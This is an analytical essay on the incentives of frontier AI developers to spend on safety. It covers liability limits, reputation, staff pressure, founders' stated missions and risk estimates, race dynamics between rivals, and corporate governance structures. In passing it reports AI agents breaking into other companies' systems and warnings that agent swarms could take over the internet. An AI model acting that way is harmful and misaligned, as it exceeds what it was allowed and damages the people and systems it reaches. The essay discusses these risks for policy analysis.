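# Mission, reputation and employee pressure as checks on AI companies' risk-taking

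## What it means for a company to price in harm to others

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. They decide how much to spend on testing their models, securing them and holding them back when something looks wrong, and these decisions affect people who have no part in the business. Laws constrain the companies to some extent, and three other things may as well: a company's leaders may care what happens to others, the company may want to protect its reputation, and its researchers may object or leave. How strong these three checks need to be depends on how much of the harm from a possible disaster the company would otherwise ignore.

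An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that the actor does not bear, such as the harm from a factory that pollutes a river. The factory internalizes the cost when it takes some or all of it into account in its decisions, for whatever reason. The reason may be a tax. *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) traces the standard advice back at least to Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 proposed taxing harmful activities at their net social cost. The reason may also be regulation or the prospect of a lawsuit, which *liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares with taxes as ways of controlling the same harm.

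River pollution is fairly easy to price. It is continuous, so officials can measure it and adjust the tax, and the factory can usually afford to pay. A catastrophe happens once or not at all, and the damage may exceed everything the company owns. Human extinction is a still more extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh, points out that people not yet born have the most to lose but cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or claim damages. Survival is also a global public good. Whoever pays for it protects everyone, so each country and company has a reason to let somebody else pay.

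Economists have two standard explanations for why societies end up with too much of this kind of risk. The first is market failure, in which companies underprice risk because others bear most of it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes AI risk as a failure to measure the private costs of AI and to price its externalities. The second is government failure. The officials who ought to correct the market have their own interests, such as re-election or good relations with an industry. Bénabou and Tirole list capture by lobbies, the limits of national jurisdiction and lack of information among the causes, and Leigh adds that a government that prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to.

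Both accounts assume that the people involved act in their own interest, which is a sensible default but may fit AI companies less well than most. In the blog post *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, Nottingham calls OpenAI and Anthropic at most "mission-constrained profit-maximizers". Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Nottingham also guesses that fewer than 100 people have the skill to lead research towards superintelligence, and that many of them are not driven by money. One reader answered that companies that need so much capital have every incentive to keep investors happy. Nottingham and the reader disagree about whether these companies, in practice, give harm to others more weight than a profit-seeker would, and neither offers data.

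### A simple model of safety spending

Suppose a company chooses an amount s, in billions of dollars, to spend on safety. The chance of a catastrophe falls as s rises:

p(s) = 0.02 · e^(−s/2)

With no spending the chance is 2%, and each further $1.4 billion halves it. The catastrophe would do damage of D = $5,000 billion. The company picks the s that minimizes

c · s + θ · p(s) · D

Here θ, the weight on outside harm, is the share of the total harm that the company counts as its own cost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The other parameter, c, is the full cost to the company of a dollar of safety spending. It equals 1 if the dollar is the only cost, and more if caution also makes the company fall behind its rivals. The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows p(s) for AI, or even whether the curve has this shape.

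The company should keep spending until one more dollar costs as much as it saves. Differentiating with respect to s gives c − 50θ · e^(−s/2) = 0, where the 50 is 0.02 × ½ × 5,000. Hence

s* = 2 · ln(50θ/c)  and  p* = 0.0004 · c/θ

For c = 1 the results are as follows.

| Weight on outside harm (θ) | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.8bn | 0.04% | $2bn |
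| 0.16 | $4.2bn | 0.25% | $12.5bn |
| 0.08 | $2.8bn | 0.5% | $25bn |
| 0.02 or less | nothing | 2% | $100bn |

A company that counts only 16% of the harm (θ = 0.16) spends $3.7 billion less on reducing risk than one that counts all of it, and the expected loss to everyone is $10.5 billion higher. Remaining risk is inversely proportional to θ, so halving θ doubles the risk. Spending changes much less with θ, which is mildly encouraging. If the real relationship between spending and risk resembles this one, a company worth hundreds of billions could afford to act as if it counted all the harm.

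The model also implies that the company would return to s* if someone else added safety work. If a charity did a billion dollars' worth of the same work for free, the company could cut its own safety budget by a billion and still be at s*. An online post, *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, makes a similar claim about real AI companies. It argues that extra work of the kind they already do usually changes the overall level of safety rather little, while more ambitious safety research or policy advocacy can shift it. In the model, s* changes when θ, c or the company's belief about p changes.

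### The judgment-proof problem

The figure of 0.16 comes from an example by Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026). Ball imagined a criminal using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion at the time, so a court could make it pay for no more than 16% of the damage. Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such disasters if avoiding them costs real money today.

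Baker thinks that goes too far, and the model supports his view. The company does have a large incentive, though it is smaller than it should be, by an amount that can be estimated. Baker would set the weight, θ, at 0.08 rather than 0.16. He supposes that an $800 billion company would be bankrupt at $400 billion of claims, because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish in the crisis. In his own calculation, which starts from a 1 in 10,000 chance of the attack, the company spends $13.3 million, while the full harm would justify spending $35.2 million.

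Valuations also change. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic at $965 billion in June, which would raise θ to 0.19 and lower the remaining risk to 0.21%. A developer within a large, varied business such as Google has more to lose than one that sells only AI.

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for the harm it causes, so liability beyond its assets does not deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000. Shavell concludes that such a party takes too little care and also takes up activities it should avoid. For example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage. The second effect matters for AI because the model above assumes the company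 is already in the business. A low θ also distorts the separate decision of whether to train a given system.

Shavell's result depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any accident it causes. An injurer with few enough assets then takes no care, as in the bottom row of the table, and above that level its care rises with its wealth. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it fell short of due care. This gives it a stronger incentive, because taking enough care removes the liability. The $800 billion company would still rather be negligent, because full care costs it $7.8 billion, while skimping costs $4.2 billion in safety spending plus an expected $2 billion in damages. Full care becomes cheaper only when the company is worth about $1.8 trillion. The rule also requires a court to determine what due care is, which may be hard for a technology with so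 little settled practice.

Other complications mostly lower θ further. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, discuss the "disappearing defendant", an injurer whom nobody brings to court. If victims of a cyberattack had only an even chance of proving which company's model the attacker used, θ would fall by half. The one known exception is that a judgment-proof party can in some conditions be too careful, according to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*. This could happen, for example, because victims can no longer claim the money an injurer has spent on care, so the injurer does not bear the full cost of that care. For an $800 billion company that spends $4 billion on safety, the effect is negligible.

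Policy can raise the limit somewhat. Shavell discussed compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for parent companies, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties, which can deter people who have no more money to lose. Insurance is the remedy that writers on AI discuss most. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that a duty to insure tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. Tomei and colleagues are hopeful about insurance for AI, but they concede that opaque systems are hard to assess and that a fault in one widely used model could affect many industries at once. Courts will also start to settle some of the open questions. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control.

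### One ceiling for three pressures

After a catastrophe, a company may face lawsuits and may also lose customers and its best researchers. The owners' total loss from all of these is limited to the value of the company, because its reputation and staff are part of what makes it worth $800 billion. If damages have already taken the full $800 billion, losing the reputation and staff costs the owners nothing more. In Ball's example, liability, reputation and departures together therefore cannot raise θ above 0.16, however strong each of them is.

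Reputation and employee pressure have an advantage over liability because customers and employees can react to careless conduct before it causes a catastrophe. A company gives little weight to a penalty that comes only with a catastrophe, because it multiplies the penalty by a small probability. It cannot discount the loss of a research team that resigns this year in the same way. In the model, a guaranteed loss of about $2 billion for taking anything less than full care, a modest sum for an $800 billion company, would be enough to raise that company's safety spending from $4.2 billion to $7.8 billion. This works only if customers or staff can see how careful the company is and mind when it is careless.

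Concern for other people has no such ceiling. A leader who counts strangers' losses in full has a θ of 1 whether the company is worth $800 billion or $8 billion, although the smaller company would struggle to find the money. The motives of a few founders and directors therefore deserve attention that they would not get in the economics of an industry such as cement. But leaders may care less than they profess, and investors may wear down their concern over time, a process known as amoral drift.

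### If the developers would die too

Some people object that none of this applies to the worst outcome. They argue that developers already have enough reason to prevent an AI from killing everyone, because they would die too.

Self-preservation gives a founder some reason for caution, since bankruptcy does not protect anyone from death. But a self-interested founder counts only their own life, or their family's, out of about eight billion. Suppose a founder owns 2% of the $800 billion company and would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Economists would say that this founder values their life at $10 million when weighing small risks. Because the founder bears two cents of every dollar the company spends on safety, self-preservation affects the company's decision like an additional loss of $10 million ÷ 0.02, or $500 million, which is tiny next to $800 billion. Even a founder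 who valued their life at $1 billion would add only $50 billion to the loss, and the remaining risk would drop from 0.25% to about 0.24%.

At $10 million per life, the lives of everyone alive today are worth $80,000 trillion, not counting future generations. A company that fully weighed that sum would spend about $27 billion to reduce the risk to one in 40 million, though this estimate extrapolates an invented curve further than is justified. The founder also stands to gain far more than the average person if things go well, so the two can have quite different reasons to accept the same chance of death.

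Even purely selfish people have a strong collective interest in AI safety. Leigh cites work by the economist Charles Jones on how much it would be worth paying to reduce existential risk from AI. Jones's baseline answer is above 8% of GDP a year, assuming people are purely selfish and put no weight on future generations. But that estimate applies when the whole society pays and the whole society benefits. A single company that paid on its own would be giving nearly all of the benefit away.

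The objection does show that beliefs about risk matter. Developers who would die in a catastrophe but carry on anyway may simply think that one is unlikely. The model multiplies the believed risk by θ, so underestimating the risk has the same effect on spending as discounting the harm. A company that counts the whole harm (θ = 1) but believes that the risk without safety spending is 0.32%, when it is really 2%, will spend $4.2 billion and leave a true risk of 0.25%. A company that counts only 16% of the harm but estimates the risk correctly will do the same. An outsider who sees only the budget therefore cannot tell whether a company is indifferent or optimistic. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because a tax or a liability rule works on an indifferent company, while better evidence works on an optimistic one.

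Good evidence about p is scarce. Leigh notes that insurers can price house fires because about one house in 300 burns each year and the records are long. No such record exists for AI catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the risks as "not only unobserved but unanticipated", and says analysts habitually infer future risks only from past experience, which it calls the Lucretius problem. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, published guesses by researchers and industry figures run from zero to well above 10%. The lecture also reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median answer, for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control, was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. Because the estimates vary so widely, a leader can choose a convenient number without being obviously wrong.

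People seem to avoid learning whether their choices hurt others when they can. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which subjects chose between two splits of money with an anonymous partner. Option A gave the subject 6 and the partner 1, while option B gave each of them 5. About three-quarters chose the fair split. In a second version, the subjects did not know whether A would hurt or help the partner, but could find out immediately for free. Half of them chose not to find out and took A. The stakes were tiny and the subjects were not running companies, but the result is a reason not to treat concern for others and beliefs about risk as separate. A leader who cares about others but would rather not know the risk may act much like one who does not care.

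### Three kinds of corporate responsibility

Bénabou and Tirole give the standard definition of corporate social responsibility as sacrificing profit in the social interest, beyond what law and contracts require. They think the term covers three different things.

The first is profitable in the long run. Managers often have reasons to favour this year's results, but a company that saves on safety today may face lawsuits, boycotts and clean-up costs later. A company with a longer view avoids these and earns more over time. In a less attractive variant, a company takes a responsible stance to placate regulators or backs rules that will hurt its competitors more than itself. Reputation belongs mainly in this first category, because an AI company that is careful because a scandal would lose it customers is protecting its profits.

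In the second kind, the company does good on behalf of its stakeholders. It passes the cost of its good conduct on to some investors who accept a lower return, some customers who accept a higher price and some employees who accept a lower wage so that the company will behave better. Staff pressure fits most naturally here. If researchers will work for less at a careful developer, or will leave a careless one, then the company's care is part of their compensation. Management is still maximizing profit by responding to a demand, as a coffee chain does when it sells fair-trade coffee.

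The third kind, which includes mission, starts with managers or directors who want the company to do good whether or not anyone asks for it. Profit is then typically lower than it could be, and investors who want the highest return will resist, so these insiders need some protection from them. Milton Friedman argued that managers should do charity with their own money. His argument is stronger against corporate donations than against a decision not to take a risk, because a founder cannot make up for a dangerous model with a personal donation. Bénabou and Tirole observe that where the aim is to refrain from harm, and the state imposes no constraint, "there is no substitute for asking the firm to behave well".

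Only the third kind can rise above the ceiling set by the company's value, because the first two are consistent with maximum profit. It therefore matters which kind a given act of caution is, but outsiders often can't tell. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested in a post that a slowdown in AI development might benefit the world, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Bloomberg, which reported this, added that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by dwelling on their dangers. The post could reflect a sincere mission, a wish to please worried staff, a sales technique, or all three.

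Statistical studies of other industries have not separated these motives. Bénabou and Tirole cite reviews that find no correlation, or a slightly positive one, between responsible behaviour and corporate returns. The first two kinds of responsibility would produce a positive correlation and the third a negative one, so a mixture of all three could produce almost any result. Profitable companies may also just be better able to afford good works. And if caution increases profits by preventing rare disasters, the effect would be visible only in a very large sample of companies, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. Evidence about their motives therefore has to come from particular decisions, especially those where caution was expensive and neither customers nor staff were asking for it.

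## Founders who say they are motivated by safety

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence all said early on that advanced AI could be catastrophic. If they meant it, their companies should behave as if θ, the weight a company gives to harm outside it, were close to 1. A leader can act on this concern when choosing what to research, when to release a model, whom to hire and whose money to take.

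### What they set out to do

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told the online forum LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", though the founders' slogan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, didn't mention danger. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses as conditions of the sale.

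OpenAI was founded partly to counter Google, which had recently bought DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed his future co-founder Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two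 years.

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. No profit-maximizer would sincerely promise this, because keeping the promise could mean giving up the largest prize in its industry. But the Charter names no outside judge of whether a rival is safety-conscious or close to success, so a leader who distrusts every rival never has to stop competing.

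OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause again, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns that was meant to reduce the temptation to release something catastrophic. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) has no such clause. He expects "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI efforts on serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer than the clause, but it covers rivals that OpenAI would not want to join. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* found that OpenAI's focus had shifted since 2018 to put more weight on economic benefits. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear how far the company considers itself bound by it.

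The press paid more attention to the removal of the word "safely". *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company had dropped it, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traced the change to the 2024 version, which OpenAI cut to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The missing word is weaker evidence of a change of heart than the missing clause, because the Charter had defined the mission in nearly the same words since 2018, also without "safely", and then set out the safety commitments separately.

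Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and Boston 25 News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* notes that the company has presented itself as the more responsible developer ever since. One early decision fits that description. By Anthropic's own account, it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the consumer market. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when, it said, the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. Few customers or investors probably asked for the delay, but this is only one case, and a young company may also have had practical reasons to wait.

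Anthropic's choice of investors has changed. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer who had long funded work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In a July 2025 memo to staff, which *WIRED* obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the idea of taking money from Gulf states. He wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on.

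Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They planned to sell nothing until they had a safe superintelligence, which would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. But they also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible", as long as safety stayed ahead.

### Stated odds of disaster

These leaders have been fairly open about the danger, though rarely precise. In the same 2011 interview, Legg put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line cited in TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed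 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for treating that risk as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In October 2023, Amodei gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, and in September 2025 he said 25%. Musk said in 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. The two men's estimates are not comparable, because a civilization can suffer a catastrophe without dying out.

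By September 2026 Amodei no longer wanted to give a single figure. When CNN asked him for the chance that AI could kill everyone, he said there was "some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high" (The Tribune, *Chance that things go wrong*). He said the risk depended on choices, and was very low on the right path but perhaps more than 10% on the wrong one. The same weekend he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (ABC7, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer also declined to choose a number at a New York City Council hearing in October, saying that neither 1%, 10% nor 20% was "remotely acceptable" (The Indian Express, *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*).

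Some of their researchers are gloomier. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one senior researcher's estimate. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in these interviews Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative. A broader survey by the research group AI Impacts, from December 2024, found a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or a similarly permanent setback, though only about a tenth of the people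 contacted replied.

Other executives see much less to fear. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he called concerns about AI safety legitimate and objected mainly to frightening the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". In 2026 he argued that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to be careful. Liability gives some reason, but Meta, too, would be unable to pay the damages from a disaster like the cyberattack Ball describes. Not all big companies take this view. Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, calls controlling something more capable than humanity "an immense challenge".

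### The marketing objection

Huang suspects that the people giving the warnings have "ulterior reasons". Critics say the warnings may impress customers and investors, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. They add that rules written in response may burden smaller rivals, and that an agreed slowdown could preserve the leaders' position. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called Amodei's pacing campaign "a ninja move" that could serve both safety and strategy. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) also quotes Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block, who favours independent evaluations but not limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves. The timing looks convenient too, since Anthropic was preparing a possible stock-market listing, according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have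 Said*.

The early record counts against the simplest version of this charge. Legg had no product to promote in 2011, and Altman published his warning months before OpenAI existed. Fear of AI could still have helped them raise money and recruit researchers who shared it, and Altman saw the commercial opportunity. In June 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

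The founders also warned less about AI's dangers for a while once they had products to sell, which is the opposite of what one would expect if fear sold products. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. Amodei published a long essay that October on how well things could go. The heads of Microsoft and Meta, which also had plenty of AI to sell, mostly played down the danger throughout. The warnings returned in 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, as one would expect if they were sincere.

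People inside the companies are better placed to judge sincerity, although they are not neutral. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". His post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), says that executives express fear in private but soften their language in the press. He was accusing both companies of recklessness, so he had little reason to advertise them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, by contrast, told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a developer pays her.

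Some of the warnings come with proposals that would burden the speaker's own company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and a government power to block their release. None of the safety rules he proposes would reduce a developer's liability, although Huang says the companies want relief from existing laws. The rules would bind Anthropic as well as other developers, though a large company can afford compliance more easily than a small one.

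The market's reaction is harder to interpret. Several large AI stocks fell 4–8% after Amodei called for a slowdown, so investors did not take it as an advertisement for the industry. But Anthropic had no listed shares, and the fund manager Gene Munster still thought it could have a "blockbuster" listing. Huang has a financial interest too, since a slowdown could reduce chip sales, so if such an interest is a reason to discount Amodei's warnings, it is also a reason to discount Huang's reassurance.

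Amodei attributes the idea that he is performing a stunt to people who know him from three-second clips on social media. He said this in an interview where he talked mainly about jobs, covered in The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). By September he was accusing the industry of having been too reassuring, telling CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). On balance, the early warnings look sincere, and the later ones are probably both sincere and useful to the company.

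### Why concern can speed a company up

Sincere concern about safety does not necessarily make a company slow down, since a worried founder may want to build the technology first if someone is going to build it anyway. OpenAI argues in its Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Amodei said in the CNN interview that going too slowly would leave "the wrong people" in charge and make disaster likely, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*

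Suppose a careful developer has one rival, and the winner of the race determines the outcome for everyone. If the rival wins, there is a 10% chance of disaster. If the developer proceeds carefully, it has a 40% chance of winning, and a win carries a 3% risk of disaster. If it goes fast, it has a 70% chance of winning, but a win carries a 5% risk. The total risk on the careful course is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 10% = 7.2%.

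| Course | Own risk | Chance of winning | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | – | 0% | 10% |
| Careful | 3% | 40% | 7.2% |
| Fast | 5% | 70% | 6.5% |
| Fast, if its risk is really 8% | 8% | 70% | 8.6% |

A wholly altruistic leader would therefore race, as would one who wanted only to win, so an outsider cannot infer much about a leader's motives from the company's speed.

But if the fast course really carries an 8% risk, racing was a mistake. The break-even point is 6%, so a leader who believes the risk is 5% can underestimate it by only one percentage point before the careful course becomes better. The rival may also respond by cutting corners. Even if the developer's own risk really is 5%, racing does more harm than the careful course if it pushes the rival's risk above about 12.3%.

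The journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI recounts an episode that follows this logic closely. Amodei, then at OpenAI, feared that larger language models would be dangerous. He argued that OpenAI should therefore build them as fast as possible but not release them immediately, and use its lead to make them safe. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but he wanted all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer for the model that became GPT-3. After OpenAI gave developers access to GPT-3 in 2020, researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers for resources to build something similar, and DeepMind put more into this line of research. OpenAI's lead was supposed to make the race safer, but the race had gained competitors. Google and Meta began competing in earnest only after ChatGPT, however.

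OpenAI's founders did not trust Google to develop advanced AI first, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI over safety. Starting each company may have been reasonable given the existing rivals, but it also added another competitor.

Dwyer's standard would rule out this reasoning. If no chance of catastrophe is acceptable, whether 1% or 20%, then a company may not take the 3% course or the 5% one, whatever its rival does. A company cannot consistently endorse that standard publicly and also justify its speed by pointing to a worse rival.

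### When two leaders reason this way

Now suppose that the rival's leader is just as altruistic. The two companies are evenly matched. At the same speed each wins half the time, and a fast company beats a careful one three times in four. Each leader believes that their own company's risk is 3% if careful and 5% if fast, and that the other company's is 10% at any speed. Each then expects these totals:

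| | The other is careful | The other is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Stay careful | 6.5% | 8.25% |
| Go fast | 6.25% | 7.5% |

Each leader thinks going fast is better whatever the other does, so both race, though neither is greedy. If each is right about their own company and wrong about the other's, the true risk is 5%, compared with 3% if both had stayed careful. If haste actually raises the risk to 8%, they have nearly tripled it.

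If both companies had accurate beliefs about each other, neither would race. If the other company is careful, the total risk is 3% when you stay careful and 4.5% when you go fast. If the other company is already fast, the total risk is 4.5% when you stay careful and 5% when you go fast. So in this example, mistrust causes the whole race. Once one company speeds up, the other also needs less mistrust to do the same, because a leader will race against a careful company only if they believe its risk is above 9%, but that threshold falls to 7% when the company is fast.

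Two such leaders would never act on the Charter's promise either, since each thinks the other is unfit to receive help. More altruism would not change this, but a credible look inside the other company might. That is one argument for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit them in September 2026. Real companies also want to win for their own sake, so better information would not end the race by itself.

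### How far to trust a founder's judgement

The argument for racing depends on a few estimates, and the person making them usually has a lot to gain from one answer. If the break-even point is 6%, a founder can justify racing by believing that their own company's risk is 5% and not 7%. A founder who wants to build the most important technology in history may find it easy to deceive themselves by that much, like the subjects in Dana's experiment who avoided the facts.

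A founder's wish for power can pass for a sense of duty to keep AI from the wrong people, since founders rarely count themselves among those people. OpenAI's founders suspected one another of this. In 2017 Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, emailed Musk that his terms would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

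Even without any bias, the people who choose to race will tend to be those who underestimate the risk. Suppose the true risk of the fast course is 8%, and twenty capable people estimate it independently, typically erring by about two percentage points in either direction. Each has roughly a 16% chance of estimating below 6% and deciding to race, so the chance that at least one races is about 97%. The other seventeen or so stay out, and their decisions go unnoticed. Something similar may happen later among the staff. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk, so the researchers who remain are likely to be more hopeful than those who have left.

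Founders also change their minds. Musk backed a call for a six-month pause in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Sutskever, who had planned to release nothing before superintelligence, said in November 2025 that he now saw more value in gradual release. Altman now calls OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading the company to its strategy of gradual release.

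When a leader becomes less cautious after releases go well, some of that is ordinary learning, and a leader who never learned anything would be worse. But releases that go well are weak evidence about rare disasters. Ten releases that each carried a 5% risk of disaster would all go well about 60% of the time. A leader who relaxes a little after each one can end up much less cautious than they were at first, without ever deciding to care less about safety.

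Irving doubts the argument's premise. He told Reuters that the companies overstate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own. In the example, if one company stops, the rival's 10% remains, so stopping beats racing only if the shock to other companies and governments brings that figure below 6.5%. Nobody has tried it, and the companies that would have to stop say it would not work.

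### What a place at the frontier can achieve

Defenders of the frontier strategy say that a safety-minded company can change how others behave, as well as run its own models carefully. Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be more open about safety. When he proposed embedded evaluators, Altman agreed within hours that OpenAI would have them too. A critic without a frontier company would probably not have received such a quick answer.

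This is a good reason for a careful company to exist, but a weaker reason for it to hurry. In the example with one rival, suppose that new laws and norms cut the rival's risk from 10% to 7%. The total risk is then 5.4% if the company is careful and 5.6% if it moves fast. The careful course is safer whenever the rival's risk is below about 7.7%, so a company that makes its rivals safer weakens its own case for racing them. Its defenders could answer that the company would lose its influence if it fell too far behind. That may be true, but nobody has shown how close to the front it needs to be.

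Defenders also argue that some safety research requires the most capable models, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in them. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. However, OpenAI was judging its own work, and it added that safety progress needed to increase relative to capability progress, which training ever larger models does not guarantee. Outsiders could also do some of this research if developers let them in. Amodei's plan would give evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, but their role would be to monitor safety practices, and research would need broader access.

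## Company structures and the pull of investors

A founder who wants to give up profit to protect people outside the company needs the legal power to do so, and must keep that power when investors object. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed this structure so that investors would not have final control. Google and Meta kept the ordinary structure but left most of the votes with their founders.

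### Who chooses the board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders. Its directors chose their own successors and owed their duties to its charitable purpose. When donations no longer covered the cost of research, OpenAI set up for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity, and the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of them. The board could dismiss the chief executive or refuse to release a model, and investors could not vote the directors out. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of a nonprofit's purpose.

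OpenAI's investors also accepted a cap on their returns of up to 100 times their investment. Under a 100-fold cap, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, with any excess going to the nonprofit. The cap reduced the reward for extreme success but mattered less for everyday decisions, because an investor whose stake has grown tenfold still gains from further profit.

A public benefit corporation has shareholders, who normally elect the board. Delaware law requires the directors to weigh profit, the company's stated public purpose, and the interests of people the company materially affects. This requirement protects directors who turn down profit but does little to make them do so. People harmed by the company cannot sue over how directors weigh these interests, and courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

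Public benefit corporation status may matter most when somebody tries to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken his suitability as an owner into account.

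Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share, called Class T, which earns no money but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect one another. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, as the company confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. To get a new one, they would have to appoint directors who agreed.

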